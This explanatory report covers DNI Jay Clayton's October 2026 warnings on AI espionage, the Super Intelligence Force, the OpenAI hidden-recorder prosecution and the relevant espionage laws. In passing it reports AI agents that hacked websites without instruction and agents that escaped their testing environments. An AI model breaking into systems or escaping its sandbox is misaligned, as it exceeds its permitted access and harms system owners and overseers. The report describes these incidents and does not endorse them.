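# Jay Clayton's October 2026 warnings on AI espionage and the accountability of AI companies

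## Jay Clayton and the Super Intelligence Force

Jay Clayton is the United States Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who oversees the country's intelligence agencies and advises the president. Since October 4, 2026, he has also chaired the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on artificial intelligence (AI). In television interviews in mid-October, he warned that government and companies must guard against foreign espionage aimed at AI, and that AI companies must answer for harm their products do, including hacks by AI systems acting on their own.

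Countering foreign espionage is part of a DNI's normal work, but holding companies accountable for their products is a job for prosecutors, regulators and courts. How much Clayton can do about accountability therefore depends on what the Force is, who sits on it and which powers its members bring from their own agencies.

The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence in general, whereas researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI that would far surpass people. According to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on September 29, 2026, telling federal agencies to adopt "super intelligence" and stop acknowledging "artificial intelligence". The Force's subject therefore includes AI already on sale as well as future AI.

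### Frontier labs, model weights and AI agents

An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training on large amounts of data, rather than from rules written by a programmer. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that develop the most capable models.

Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers inside the model, called weights, until its outputs are good enough. A lab may spend vast sums on training, but the weights are stored as computer files, and anyone who copies them can run the model on their own machines. A thief would also escape the lab's monitoring and could try to remove the model's safeguards. Weights are therefore an obvious target for a foreign intelligence service, though labs have other things worth stealing.

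An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, with little or no human direction between them. For example, an engineer might ask an agent to find out why a website is slow. The agent might read the site's code, run a test, change a setting and test again before the engineer looks at the result. This freedom makes agents useful, but it also creates a risk that an agent may enter a computer system without permission. Such an entry is an agent hack if no person told the agent to break in. Investigators of an ordinary hack look for the person who carried it out, but in an agent hack the people most closely involved are those who built the agent and those who set it to work, and perhaps none of them wanted a break-in.

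### What the DNI can and cannot do

The office dates from the reforms that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001, when Congress wanted someone to make the intelligence agencies work together. There are now 18, spread over six federal departments and two independent agencies. They include the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the National Security Agency and the intelligence side of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). The questionnaire that the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) sent Clayton before his hearing listed three core responsibilities for a DNI: to serve as the president's principal intelligence adviser, to lead the agencies as a group, and to oversee the National Intelligence Program, their main shared budget.

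In his replies, Clayton described the job as setting priorities, managing money and checking that the agencies obey the law. The job involves little direct command. In covert action, for example, the president decides, the CIA carries out the operation, and the DNI advises and oversees without operational control. The DNI shares responsibility for the military's intelligence agencies with the Pentagon. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that Clayton compared the office to a corporate board of directors at the hearing. He told senators it should settle disputes and set strategy, and leave daily operations to the agencies. The office has also shrunk, losing roughly 30 percent of its staff over five rounds of layoffs, according to GovCon Wire's *Jay Clayton Confirmed as Director of National Intelligence*.

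The office can help most with espionage. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center, whose director works under the DNI, sets the national strategy for detecting and stopping foreign spies. Clayton promised the Senate Intelligence Committee that he would share information about foreign cyber threats with private companies as far as the law and the protection of secrets allow. This could be valuable to a frontier lab, since an intelligence agency may learn of a planned theft well before the lab does. But a DNI does not charge spies with crimes. In his answers to the committee, Clayton said that the Attorney General leads the Justice Department and the FBI in investigating and prosecuting counterintelligence crimes.

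The DNI has no general power over AI developers. The duty to ensure compliance with the law covers the intelligence agencies, not the public or business. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, one of the most important tools for collecting intelligence, permits the government to target only foreigners outside the United States. (The authority lapsed in June 2026, although collection continued.) The promises about AI that Clayton made in the questionnaire concern the agencies as users and buyers, and would not help somebody whose network an AI agent had broken into. He agreed to test AI systems whose outputs would be the main basis for decisions affecting privacy, civil liberties or life, and not to punish suppliers of AI for their political views.

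Clayton drew another limit after the hearing, when senators asked about the legal basis for certain presidential powers on domestic terrorism and elections. He replied in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Post-Hearing Questions for the Record for Walter Clayton* (2026) that the White House Counsel's Office and the Attorney General, not the DNI, were responsible for giving the president legal advice. Less than three months later, he was chairing a task force whose first assignment is largely legal. His career partly explains the mismatch.

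### Clayton's path to the post

Clayton is a corporate lawyer by background, with degrees in engineering, economics and law. He was a partner at the New York firm Sullivan & Cromwell, where he helped lead the corporate practice and the cybersecurity group. From May 2017 to December 2020 he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. In that time the commission brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions, with over $10 billion in penalties and repaid profits, according to *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* (2026), a release from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). He later chaired the board of the investment firm Apollo Global Management. In April 2025 he became US Attorney for the Southern District of New York, the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan.

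Clayton could take companies to court in both of those government jobs, but he cannot do so as DNI. The law calls for a DNI with extensive national security expertise. Clayton acknowledged that he had never directly managed intelligence activities, but pointed to terrorism and espionage cases in New York and to his work at the SEC on the risks of investing in Chinese companies.

Trump announced the nomination on June 11, 2026, as Axios' *Trump picks Jay Clayton for Director of National Intelligence* (2026) reported. Six days later, he tried to make Congress act on a voter identification bill by telling Clayton not to appear at the planned hearing, according to PBS's *Clayton confirmation hearing postponed* (2026). The hearing took place on July 15.

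AI came up repeatedly. Clayton called it "a game changer" and both an opportunity and a threat for intelligence agencies, according to IANS's *Trump Intelligence nominee puts China's economic challenge, AI in focus* (2026). The United States restricts exports of advanced computer chips, and Clayton linked AI to trade by recalling cases in which people had tried to divert restricted chips to China. He said intelligence agencies should work closely with the departments responsible for commerce and technology on such problems. This reflected his more general view that national security and economic security are "synonymous" and that adversaries look for economic as well as military ways to harm Americans. On that view, the theft of a company's technology is a matter for the intelligence agencies even when no government secret is involved.

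Senators followed up in writing. Michael Bennet, a Democrat, asked Clayton to support legislation on sharing intelligence about how adversaries use advanced AI, and Clayton committed to working with the committee to keep adversaries from using AI to undermine US security. The committee's Republican chairman, Tom Cotton, asked whether China and other countries were probably running a campaign to discourage building AI data centers in the United States. Clayton answered that, as a nominee, he did not know whether there was any intelligence reporting on this, but he agreed to have the agencies monitor foreign propaganda if confirmed.

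One of Clayton's written answers gives a standard for judging the October interviews. Bennet asked whether Clayton's public statements about foreign threats to elections would rest on credible intelligence reporting. Clayton replied more broadly that his public statements as DNI would always reflect the agencies' current assessments. By that standard, a DNI's warning about espionage should rest on classified analysis. Outsiders usually cannot check that analysis and must rely on the official's word.

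Some Democrats at first saw Clayton as a steadying alternative to Bill Pulte, the acting director, whom they accused of politicizing intelligence. They turned against him after his confirmation hearing, where he repeatedly declined to say directly that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election. He also faced criticism over subpoenas his office had issued to New York Times journalists, which the Justice Department soon withdrew. Defense One's *Senate confirms Clayton as Trump's next intelligence director* (2026) describes this loss of support. The committee approved the nomination 9–8 on July 21, the full Senate confirmed him 51–47 on July 28, and he took office on August 3.

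### The slowdown debate

The Force came out of an argument over whether AI was moving too fast. AI agents from leading labs had been involved in several security incidents during the summer of 2026, and in September two Anthropic researchers warned that AI could lead to human extinction. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a three-step framework for pacing development to allow more time to manage the risks. Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI immediately endorsed it, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was among those who disagreed. Trump responded on September 14 that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. He blamed a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, which he said pleased only China. KSL's *Trump says US has tools to keep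 AI safe*, a Reuters report, quotes these posts, but none of the quoted passages names a law. The Force starts from Trump's claim that existing powers are sufficient, and whether they are depends on those unnamed statutes.

### What the Force is

Trump had said in September that he would appoint an AI czar and create an "AI Force", which he hinted would resemble the Space Force, the military branch he founded in his first term. The body he announced on October 4 was much more modest. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives the aims from his social media post, which are to keep America in the lead in super intelligence and to protect the interests and improve the lives of Americans. The Force is to coordinate the government's dealings with consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, AI companies and providers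 of critical infrastructure such as electricity and water. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump's description does not assign it any role in investigating companies or imposing penalties.

Trump named Clayton as chair and three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management. The wider membership reportedly includes Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Condoleezza Rice, who was Secretary of State under George W. Bush. *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (Yildirim, 2026) gives this list, and *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also includes Vance and Bessent.

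Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that the Force would have 120 days to work out how much responsibility the federal government should take in AI development. According to Yildirim's account of the interview, the members will examine how far current law reaches and discuss what Congress should do. If the period began on October 4, it ends around February 1, 2027, so Clayton's mid-October remarks on accountability came near the start of the review and cannot be its findings. The Force's direction was already fairly clear, though, as Gold (2026) wrote on October 19 in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that it was concentrating on using current law to get AI companies to behave responsibly.

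Clayton also made clear that he does not want to slow the industry down. He told the Journal that the risk of not being first in AI was high, because falling behind would increase the dangers from adversaries, while leading would put the country in a better position to deal with them. This argument fits the espionage warning, since a lead is worth little if a rival can copy it. It is harder to reconcile with the warning about accountability, because a company under pressure to be first has a reason to release products before testing them thoroughly. Clayton would have to rely on the fear of legal consequences to hold it back.

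### Who could enforce anything

Stan points out that the Force has no statutory authority (power that Congress grants by law), no budget and no place in the formal structure of government. Without statutory authority, it cannot write binding rules, compel a company to hand over records or impose a fine. It can call people together, advise the president and coordinate what agencies do. Only an agency that already has the legal power can take stronger action.

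Ferguson is the only one of the four leaders who runs an agency with broad authority over private business. The FTC enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and can investigate and sue companies. Ferguson has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the research nonprofit METR over AI agents that escaped their testing environments. Stan notes that this puts him in an awkward position because the Force is supposed to coordinate with two of the companies he is investigating. It may also give the Force some influence it would otherwise lack, since the labs know that one of its vice chairs can follow up with formal demands.

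The other leaders have less power over AI companies. The Pentagon is a large customer and can write security or safety terms into its contracts, but those terms affect only companies that want its business. The Office of Personnel Management deals with the federal workforce. Bessent, a reported member, heads the Treasury, which can impose financial sanctions on foreign individuals and organizations. Sanctions could be useful against foreigners who steal AI technology but would do little about a careless American developer.

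Neither Trump's four leaders nor the further members Yildirim lists include the Attorney General, who heads the Justice Department and would decide whether to prosecute a company over an agent hack or a foreign agent over stolen weights. The reported list may be incomplete, and the Attorney General can cooperate with the Force without being a member. But none of the Force's four leaders holds the criminal power over AI companies that Trump spoke of.

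The Force is still important because its chair reports directly to the president and already sits in the cabinet, and agencies tend to pay attention to such a person. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, observed that the appointment puts an intelligence chief in charge of broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. Clayton may well be able to persuade other officials to act, but what they can do then depends on their own statutes.

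### Timeline, September 29 to October 18, 2026

- **September 29:** Trump signs the executive order on the term "super intelligence". At the White House, technology leaders sign a voluntary accord on AI risks.
- **October 1:** Trump tells Axios that he will name an AI czar within three or four days.
- **October 4:** Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force and its four leaders, with Clayton as chair.
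- **October 15:** The news site Semafor reports that the Force is getting to work.
- **October 16 to 18:** Clayton gives the television interviews on AI espionage and the accountability of AI companies.

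## What Clayton said in the October interviews

Clayton gave the two warnings in separate interviews. On Friday, October 16, he discussed espionage and cyber risk on the business channel CNBC. On *My View with Lara Trump*, a Fox News program, he said that AI companies are responsible when their products hack websites. Fox News published a report on that interview on Sunday, October 18.

### The Force's first meeting

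The Force held its first official meeting on October 15, the day before the CNBC interview. According to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, its members adopted a charter and agreed to commission a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. The council will evaluate AI risk in three areas: cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure; biosecurity and "dual-use" (civilian and military) applications; and "model control and accountability".

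Accountability was therefore a subject on which the Force had only just asked for advice when Clayton spoke about it on television.

Gold also counts the Force's 120 days from the charter's adoption, which would end the period on February 12, 2027, about a week and a half later than if it had begun with Trump's announcement.

### CNBC: espionage and cyber risk

Clayton told CNBC that commercial and state-sponsored espionage were "realities" and that companies and government "need to be wary". Commercial espionage is spying for business advantage, which a rival firm may do without government backing, so his warning was not only about hostile states. He named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as technically capable, which is not an accusation that any of them committed a particular theft.

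The interview also covered a criminal case against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a former OpenAI employee and Saudi national. Prosecutors allege that he put a recording device in a conference room used by an OpenAI executive. Clayton said the case pointed to efforts to overtake or keep pace with the United States in AI, according to EconoTimes' *Jay Clayton Says AI Amplifies Risks to U.S. Digital Infrastructure* (2026). This claim about motive goes further than the charge, which concerns intercepting conversations. Prosecutors had not charged Alfozan with espionage, and Saudi Arabia is not one of the four countries Clayton named.

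Some coverage blurred this difference. *DNI and Super Intelligence Chairman Jay Clayton Discusses Status of SI Force* (Sundance, 2026), a conservative blog post that carried the CNBC clip, listed "an OpenAI espionage case" among the topics. Researchers quoted in the trade press article *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) said AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access. That advice applies whoever the recording was meant for, and it makes Clayton's general call to be wary somewhat more specific.

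Clayton also said on CNBC that AI "amplifies" existing cyber risks. EconoTimes reports that he was speaking about the digital infrastructure behind public goods, national defense and global communications. This concern is about attackers using AI, rather than stealing it as in his espionage warning. For example, a water utility with outdated software was vulnerable before AI agents existed, but an attacker with an agent might find the flaw sooner and try the same method on many utilities at once.

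Clayton spoke of hardening digital infrastructure and staying ahead. Hardening means making systems more difficult to break into, for instance by fixing known flaws and limiting who can log in. It would help protect the water utility from both a foreign intelligence service and an AI agent that nobody had told to break in, since neither could use a flaw that had been fixed. But it would do little about a recorder in a conference room. Staying ahead, an aim Clayton had already described to the Wall Street Journal, makes the espionage problem more pressing, because a bigger lead gives a rival more to gain by copying.

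### My View with Lara Trump

Lara Trump is the president's daughter-in-law and a former co-chair of the Republican National Committee. On its page for *My View with Lara Trump* (2025), Fox News advertises in-depth interviews with "the men and women who make this country great", which suggests a friendly setting for an administration official. The program began in 2025 on Saturday evenings. If it still aired on Saturdays in October 2026, the interview was broadcast on October 17, the day before the Fox report.

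Fox filed the report, *Trump intel chief warns AI firms on hacks* (Bacall, 2026), under *My View*, so references to a Fox News interview and to a Lara Trump interview appear to mean the same conversation.

According to Bacall's summary, Clayton warned AI companies that "they are responsible when their products hack websites". Fox's title for the web page mentions "rogue agents", so the warning evidently extended to agents acting on their own. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had carried out hacks that summer. In August, Reuters' *Trump's tech ties come under fire after AI agents go rogue* (2026) reported that critics blamed the government's limited response on Trump's ties to the technology industry. Clayton's words were firmer than that response, but a company faces no penalty from a televised warning unless an agency or a court follows it up.

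The word "responsible" in Clayton's remark, as Fox summarized it, could refer to everyday responsibility, civil liability or criminal guilt, and how much the warning means depends on which he meant. Suppose a customer sends an agent to compare prices, and the agent breaks into a retailer's website. The developer could take responsibility in the everyday sense by apologizing, correcting the model and helping the retailer repair the site. It could still deny both that it owed the retailer anything for lost sales, which is a question of civil liability, and that it had committed a crime, which requires a higher standard of proof.

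The word "products" does not settle the matter either. American law has special rules on defective products, and lawyers dispute how far they apply to software. The word is weak evidence that Clayton was taking a side in that dispute, because it comes from Fox's summary.

### The "cop on the beat"

Fox wrote in its headline that Clayton "says new department is the 'cop on the beat'". Fox put only "cop on the beat" in quotation marks, so "new department" may be an editor's phrase rather than Clayton's. It almost certainly refers to the Force.

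The Force is a task force, as Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal AI task force* (2026) called it when Trump announced it. It is not a federal department, because creating one takes an act of Congress and Congress has passed none for the Force. A reader who took the headline literally would think that the United States had acquired an AI regulator.

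American officials often use "cop on the beat" to describe regulators, including the SEC, which Clayton used to run. Unlike those regulators, the Force has to rely on others for enforcement.

The most obvious candidate is the FTC. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, and Clayton as the two heads of the Force. But the FTC is more than a century old, so it does not fit the description "new". Clayton most likely meant that the Force would look out for misconduct and get existing agencies to act on it. This fits Gold's account of a body focused on current law, and one of the three subcommittees that the Force set up at its first meeting deals with law enforcement and responsibility.

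### Which guardrails?

Fox's summary also mentions that the White House was moving to establish AI "guardrails", but does not specify any. The word marks a change of tone, since Trump had written in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. It is less clear whether the policy had also changed. A week before the interviews, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House wanted to keep AI safe through lawsuits instead of new rules.

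Guardrails are meant to prevent harm, while lawsuits usually begin after it has occurred. The threat of lawsuits can also help prevent harm if it makes developers more careful, and the administration may have had that in mind. But Fox's summary included no new safety requirement.

In November, the Force's members discussed how to get critical sectors to report AI-powered cyberattacks, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). If this work leads to more reports, they could help the government notice an agent hack quickly, but they would come from the organizations under attack and would not by themselves require a developer to do anything differently.

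### What the remarks left open

The largest gap is the legal basis for holding companies responsible. Neither EconoTimes' account of the CNBC interview nor Fox's headline and summary mentions a statute that would make a developer answer for a hack by an AI agent, and Trump had not named one in September either. The omission matters because a policy of relying on lawsuits works only if the people harmed have grounds to sue. Stanciuc reported that experts doubted whether US law covers rogue agents, and that members of Congress were drafting bills. When Clayton said companies "are" responsible, he was treating a question that lawyers were still arguing about as settled.

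The published accounts do not mention a penalty either. A company that does not know whether it risks a modest fine, a large damages award or a criminal conviction has little to weigh against the cost of delaying a release for more testing.

Fox's summary also refers only to AI companies in general, although the hacks reported in August involved OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI came up on CNBC as the alleged target of a secret recording, but its agents were also among those behind the hacks. It may therefore need the government's help against spies while the government is deciding whether to hold it responsible for a break-in.

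In his reported remarks on espionage, Clayton relied on a criminal case that was already public and on the general abilities of four countries, and gave no new evidence that a foreign state had stolen AI technology. Given his promise to senators about such statements, he may well have had classified reasons for concern, but viewers could not tell from these remarks whether he did.

The accounts also give no date for any rules. The 120-day deadline applies only to the Force's own work. If its members conclude that current law is too weak, Congress would have to act, and Clayton's reported remarks did not commit the administration to asking for legislation.

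## The hidden recorder at OpenAI and the law on espionage

On October 9, 2026, a week before the CNBC interview, the FBI arrested Alfozan, a 35-year-old engineer, over the recorder hidden in an executive conference room at OpenAI in San Francisco. He has pleaded not guilty. Clayton took the case as a sign that others are trying to catch up with American AI. But the only charge is a wiretapping offense, and prosecutors can win a conviction without showing why anybody wanted the recordings.

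### The alleged sequence

*OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (Combs, 2026) reports that Alfozan joined OpenAI in July 2025 and had earlier worked at Meta. Prosecutors say the preparations began in August 2026, when he started asking a productivity tool about OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars. He allegedly asked where executives met and where outside partners usually came for meetings. *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which draws on the Justice Department's announcement and BBC reporting, dates these questions from August 17 to September 16.

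According to the complaint, somebody began using an AI chatbot to design a recorder on September 24. The account was associated with Alfozan's wife, but prosecutors say it shared several identifiers with his own. Kanchwala (2026), in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*, notes that the department's announcement mentions no charge against her. On September 27 and 28, the account allegedly asked about a device with a particular MAC address, a number that identifies one piece of network hardware. The recorder that OpenAI found on September 30 had the same address. If prosecutors can prove this, it is strong evidence, because an outsider had no obvious way to know the address before the discovery.

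OpenAI staff found the recorder in a USB port on the back of a television. Someone had concealed it in toilet paper and encrypted its contents, and OpenAI concluded it had been there since about September 28. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) adds that security cameras had shown Alfozan near the room on several earlier dates, although he was not authorized to enter it or join meetings there.

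On October 5, he allegedly went into the room and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, security staff opened an unattended bag in another room and found his wallet, his ID and a second, similar recorder. OpenAI reported him to the FBI and fired him. The FBI arrested him on October 9, three days before he was due to fly to Riyadh via Istanbul on a one-way ticket.

The thumb-sized device had a microphone and could connect to a camera, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested after hiding recording device in conference room*. The chatbot prompts included requests for voice-activated recording, live listening through a web browser, and a way to recover encrypted recordings from a removed memory card. The finished device may not have had all of these features. When the case became public, it was unclear what, if anything, the recorder had captured.

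Executives used the room for leadership meetings and for briefings with government officials and business partners. The complaint says they often discussed unpublished research, product plans and OpenAI's technical progress there. OpenAI said in October that it had no indications of Alfozan "inappropriately accessing or exfiltrating model weights, source code, or customer data". That is reassuring about the company's files, but it does not cover conversations in the room.

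### The Saudi connection and the defense's answer

The Justice Department's first announcement did not accuse any government of involvement. Prosecutors set out Saudi links in a memo they filed on the night of October 18, two days after Clayton spoke to CNBC, to persuade a judge to keep Alfozan in jail.

ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) describes the memo. Alfozan allegedly exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026, most recently on October 5, the day he allegedly looked behind the television. The royal wanted him to join a new AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. In May, the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and Alfozan answered "100", which prosecutors read as agreement. He also said he would not leave OpenAI until his stock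 vested. Investigators found a note titled "Riyadh tasks", last edited on September 13, which listed finding an apartment, a job for his wife and a Saudi passport for his son.

Prosecutors also said that a Saudi military official had booked and paid for the flight on which Alfozan's wife left the country after the arrest. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, Alfozan's lawyer said that the official was the wife's brother-in-law, that she had left because of a visa problem, and that she planned to return to support her husband.

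On October 19 Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held without bail, finding a "significant" risk that he would not appear in court, as Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reported. Tse was troubled by a letter in which the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to cover the bond, whatever the amount.

The defense has said little about the recorder. Alfozan's first lawyer, William Pernik, called the allegations out of character and promised to investigate who was responsible and why. That wording would allow the defense to argue that someone else planted the device. Alfozan pleaded not guilty on November 6.

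On November 24, Tse agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond. Alfozan was to put up $500,000 and three longtime friends were to guarantee the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). He must wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. "The government doesn't have that."

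The remark matters because the same judge had taken the Saudi links seriously five weeks earlier. But Tse was ruling on bail, and had to decide whether Alfozan would flee using the evidence available in November. Prosecutors had told the court that their investigation was not finished.

The two sides disagree about what that investigation has found. The defense said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or working as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of recordings made at OpenAI throughout September, many with discussions of what "may be trade secrets". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), citing CNBC, reports both statements. Both can be true if prosecutors have the recordings but cannot show what Alfozan meant to do with them.

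The dates of the files are also puzzling, because a recorder installed around September 28 cannot have produced recordings from earlier in the month. Those files must have come from another device or an earlier installation. If Alfozan was only recording meetings he attended, they would be much weaker evidence of espionage.

Jury selection is due to begin on January 20, 2027. Alfozan therefore went into December awaiting trial on a single count.

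### Four laws and what each requires

The Espionage Act of 1917 protects information about national defense. A company's research plans usually fall under other laws. Four of those laws could apply to a case like Alfozan's, but prosecutors have used only the first.

| Law | What prosecutors must prove | Usual maximum for an individual |
|---|---|---|
| Wiretapping (18 U.S.C. 2511) | The defendant intentionally used a device, or tried to, to intercept a private spoken conversation | 5 years in prison and a $250,000 fine |
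| Theft of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. 1832) | The defendant knowingly stole a trade secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, intending or knowing that this would injure the owner | 10 years and $250,000 |
| Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. 1831) | The defendant knowingly stole a trade secret, intending or knowing that this would benefit a foreign government, a body it controls or its agent | 15 years and $5 million |
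| Acting as a foreign agent (18 U.S.C. 951) | The defendant agreed to act in the United States under a foreign government's direction or control, and did so without first notifying the Attorney General | 10 years and $250,000 |

The wiretapping law fits the allegations closely. People in a closed executive meeting reasonably expect that nobody is secretly recording them, and the law covers bugging on the premises of a business whose work affects interstate commerce, as OpenAI's does. It also punishes anyone who "endeavors" to intercept a conversation, so prosecutors would not have to decrypt the device or show that it recorded any speech. They mainly have to prove that Alfozan planted it or tried to use it. The footage they have described shows him near the room before the discovery and behind the television a week after the installation. To connect him with the installation, they may need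 the chatbot prompts, which came from an account in his wife's name.

Federal law generally lets people record conversations they take part in, unless they do so to commit a crime or another legal wrong. For the September audio files, prosecutors would therefore need to show which conversations Alfozan was not part of, or that he made the recordings for such a purpose.

Theft of trade secrets requires more proof. A trade secret is information that has economic value because others do not know it, and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Unpublished research discussed in a restricted room could easily qualify, but prosecutors would have to identify a particular secret, and so far they have said only that some discussions may contain them. They would also have to show that Alfozan intended somebody other than OpenAI to profit, and that he meant or knew it would hurt the company.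 The person who profits can be the thief himself, so an engineer who took secrets to start his own business could be guilty with no foreign buyer involved. The public allegations do not include any plan for using the recordings.

Economic espionage also requires a stolen trade secret, but instead of an economic motive, prosecutors must show that the defendant knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government or an organization it controls. They need not show that the government asked for the secret or received it. An engineer who copied a lab's training methods to use in a new job at a foreign state-owned AI company could meet that test, even if nobody at the company knew. In Alfozan's case, prosecutors would have to connect the recordings to the Saudi AI initiative and show that the state controlled it or stood to benefit. The messages ABC News quotes are about a job, and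 the ones prosecutors have made public do not mention recordings. A member of the royal family also does not automatically count as the government, since the family has thousands of members and many hold no office.

The foreign agent law concerns a person's relationship with another country and does not require a secret or a theft, which can make it easier to use against people who collect information for that country. The same prosecutors' office used this law in 2019 against two former Twitter employees and another man. The US Department of Justice alleged in an affidavit that the third man had acted "under the direction and control" of Saudi Arabia. A jury later convicted one of the employees, who had managed media partnerships in the Middle East. The US Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Found Guilty of Acting as an Agent* describes a scheme in which he took bribes to obtain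 information about Twitter's users for Saudi Arabia and its royal family.

That case involved a payment and a service in return. Prosecutors have not described either one in Alfozan's case. The Saudi help they have cited, the flight for his wife and the offer of bail, came after his arrest, so it could not have been payment in advance for the recording. It might have been a reward for earlier work, or just help for a citizen in trouble. To charge him under this law, prosecutors would need evidence that, before he acted, he had agreed to take instructions from a Saudi official.

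The choice of charge may also reflect time pressure. Alfozan's one-way flight on October 12 left the FBI little time to trace messages and money, but it already had a recorder and camera footage. Prosecutors can add counts later, and they warned in their October memo that Alfozan could face "additional serious charges", though reports of the November hearing mention none.

### Does the case show others trying to catch up?

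Clayton had linked the arrest to international competition before he went on CNBC. In a statement the Justice Department published on October 13, he said the arrest underscored why "winning the global super intelligence race is a national security prerogative" and why Trump's creation of the Force was so important. The second point is weak because OpenAI's own staff found the recorder on September 30, four days before Trump announced the Force.

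The evidence for his reading of the motive is stronger. Saudi Arabia wants an AI industry, someone in its royal family was recruiting an OpenAI engineer to help build one, and prosecutors say this engineer had dozens of recordings from inside the company and a one-way ticket to Riyadh. The "Riyadh tasks" note also suggests he was planning a permanent move, although the trip was officially parental leave. Any counterintelligence official would want to investigate those facts together.

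But most of them became public only after the interview. On October 16, viewers knew that a Saudi citizen had been charged with bugging an executive meeting room, and his nationality is not evidence of his purpose. Clayton may have seen more of the FBI's evidence, but any such evidence has not yet led to an espionage charge. In late November, a judge who had heard the prosecutors' arguments saw no account of spying in them.

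Recruiting engineers is also different from stealing technology, though both are ways to catch up. AI companies worldwide try to hire engineers from frontier labs, and the royal's reported messages would look ordinary if they came from a recruiter in California. The messages support the claim that Saudi Arabia wants to catch up, but they do not show that it wanted Alfozan to plant a recorder.

Other motives, including money, could explain a hidden recorder. CNBC reported that Alfozan was a venture partner at a Saudi investment firm. Early knowledge of OpenAI's products or deals could be valuable to any investor, although nobody has accused the firm of wrongdoing. Goswami (2026), in *Saudi national arrested over alleged planting of recording device at OpenAI*, observes that people have pursued startup espionage "for far less". An employee waiting for stock to vest might want to hear executives'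 plans for the company or for him. Alfozan might also have wanted to bring confidential information to a new employer that had not asked for it. Prosecutors have not published evidence that singles out any of these explanations, and they may fail to prove that Alfozan planted the device.

The January trial may not settle whether Alfozan was working for Saudi Arabia, for an investor or for himself. The wiretapping count does not require a motive, so a jury could convict him without deciding that question.

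## How foreign states steal AI technology and use AI to spy

"AI espionage" can mean stealing technology from AI companies or using AI to spy on other targets. Clayton's espionage warning on CNBC was about theft, but his remark that AI amplifies cyber risks also covers spying done with AI.

The best-documented cases of copying involve employees who steal documents and rivals who train their own models on the answers of a lab's models. Hackers could also break into a lab and copy a model's weights, which would usually be worth more, but there is much less public evidence that anyone has done this. The US government has not publicly proved that a foreign state ordered any of the thefts described below.

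### Insiders: the case of Linwei Ding

If the allegations are true, Alfozan did not need to break into OpenAI because he worked there. Linwei Ding was also an insider, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. He was the first person convicted of AI-related economic espionage, but a judge later overturned that part of the verdict.

According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. In the same period he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and then began founding his own, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less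 than two weeks later.

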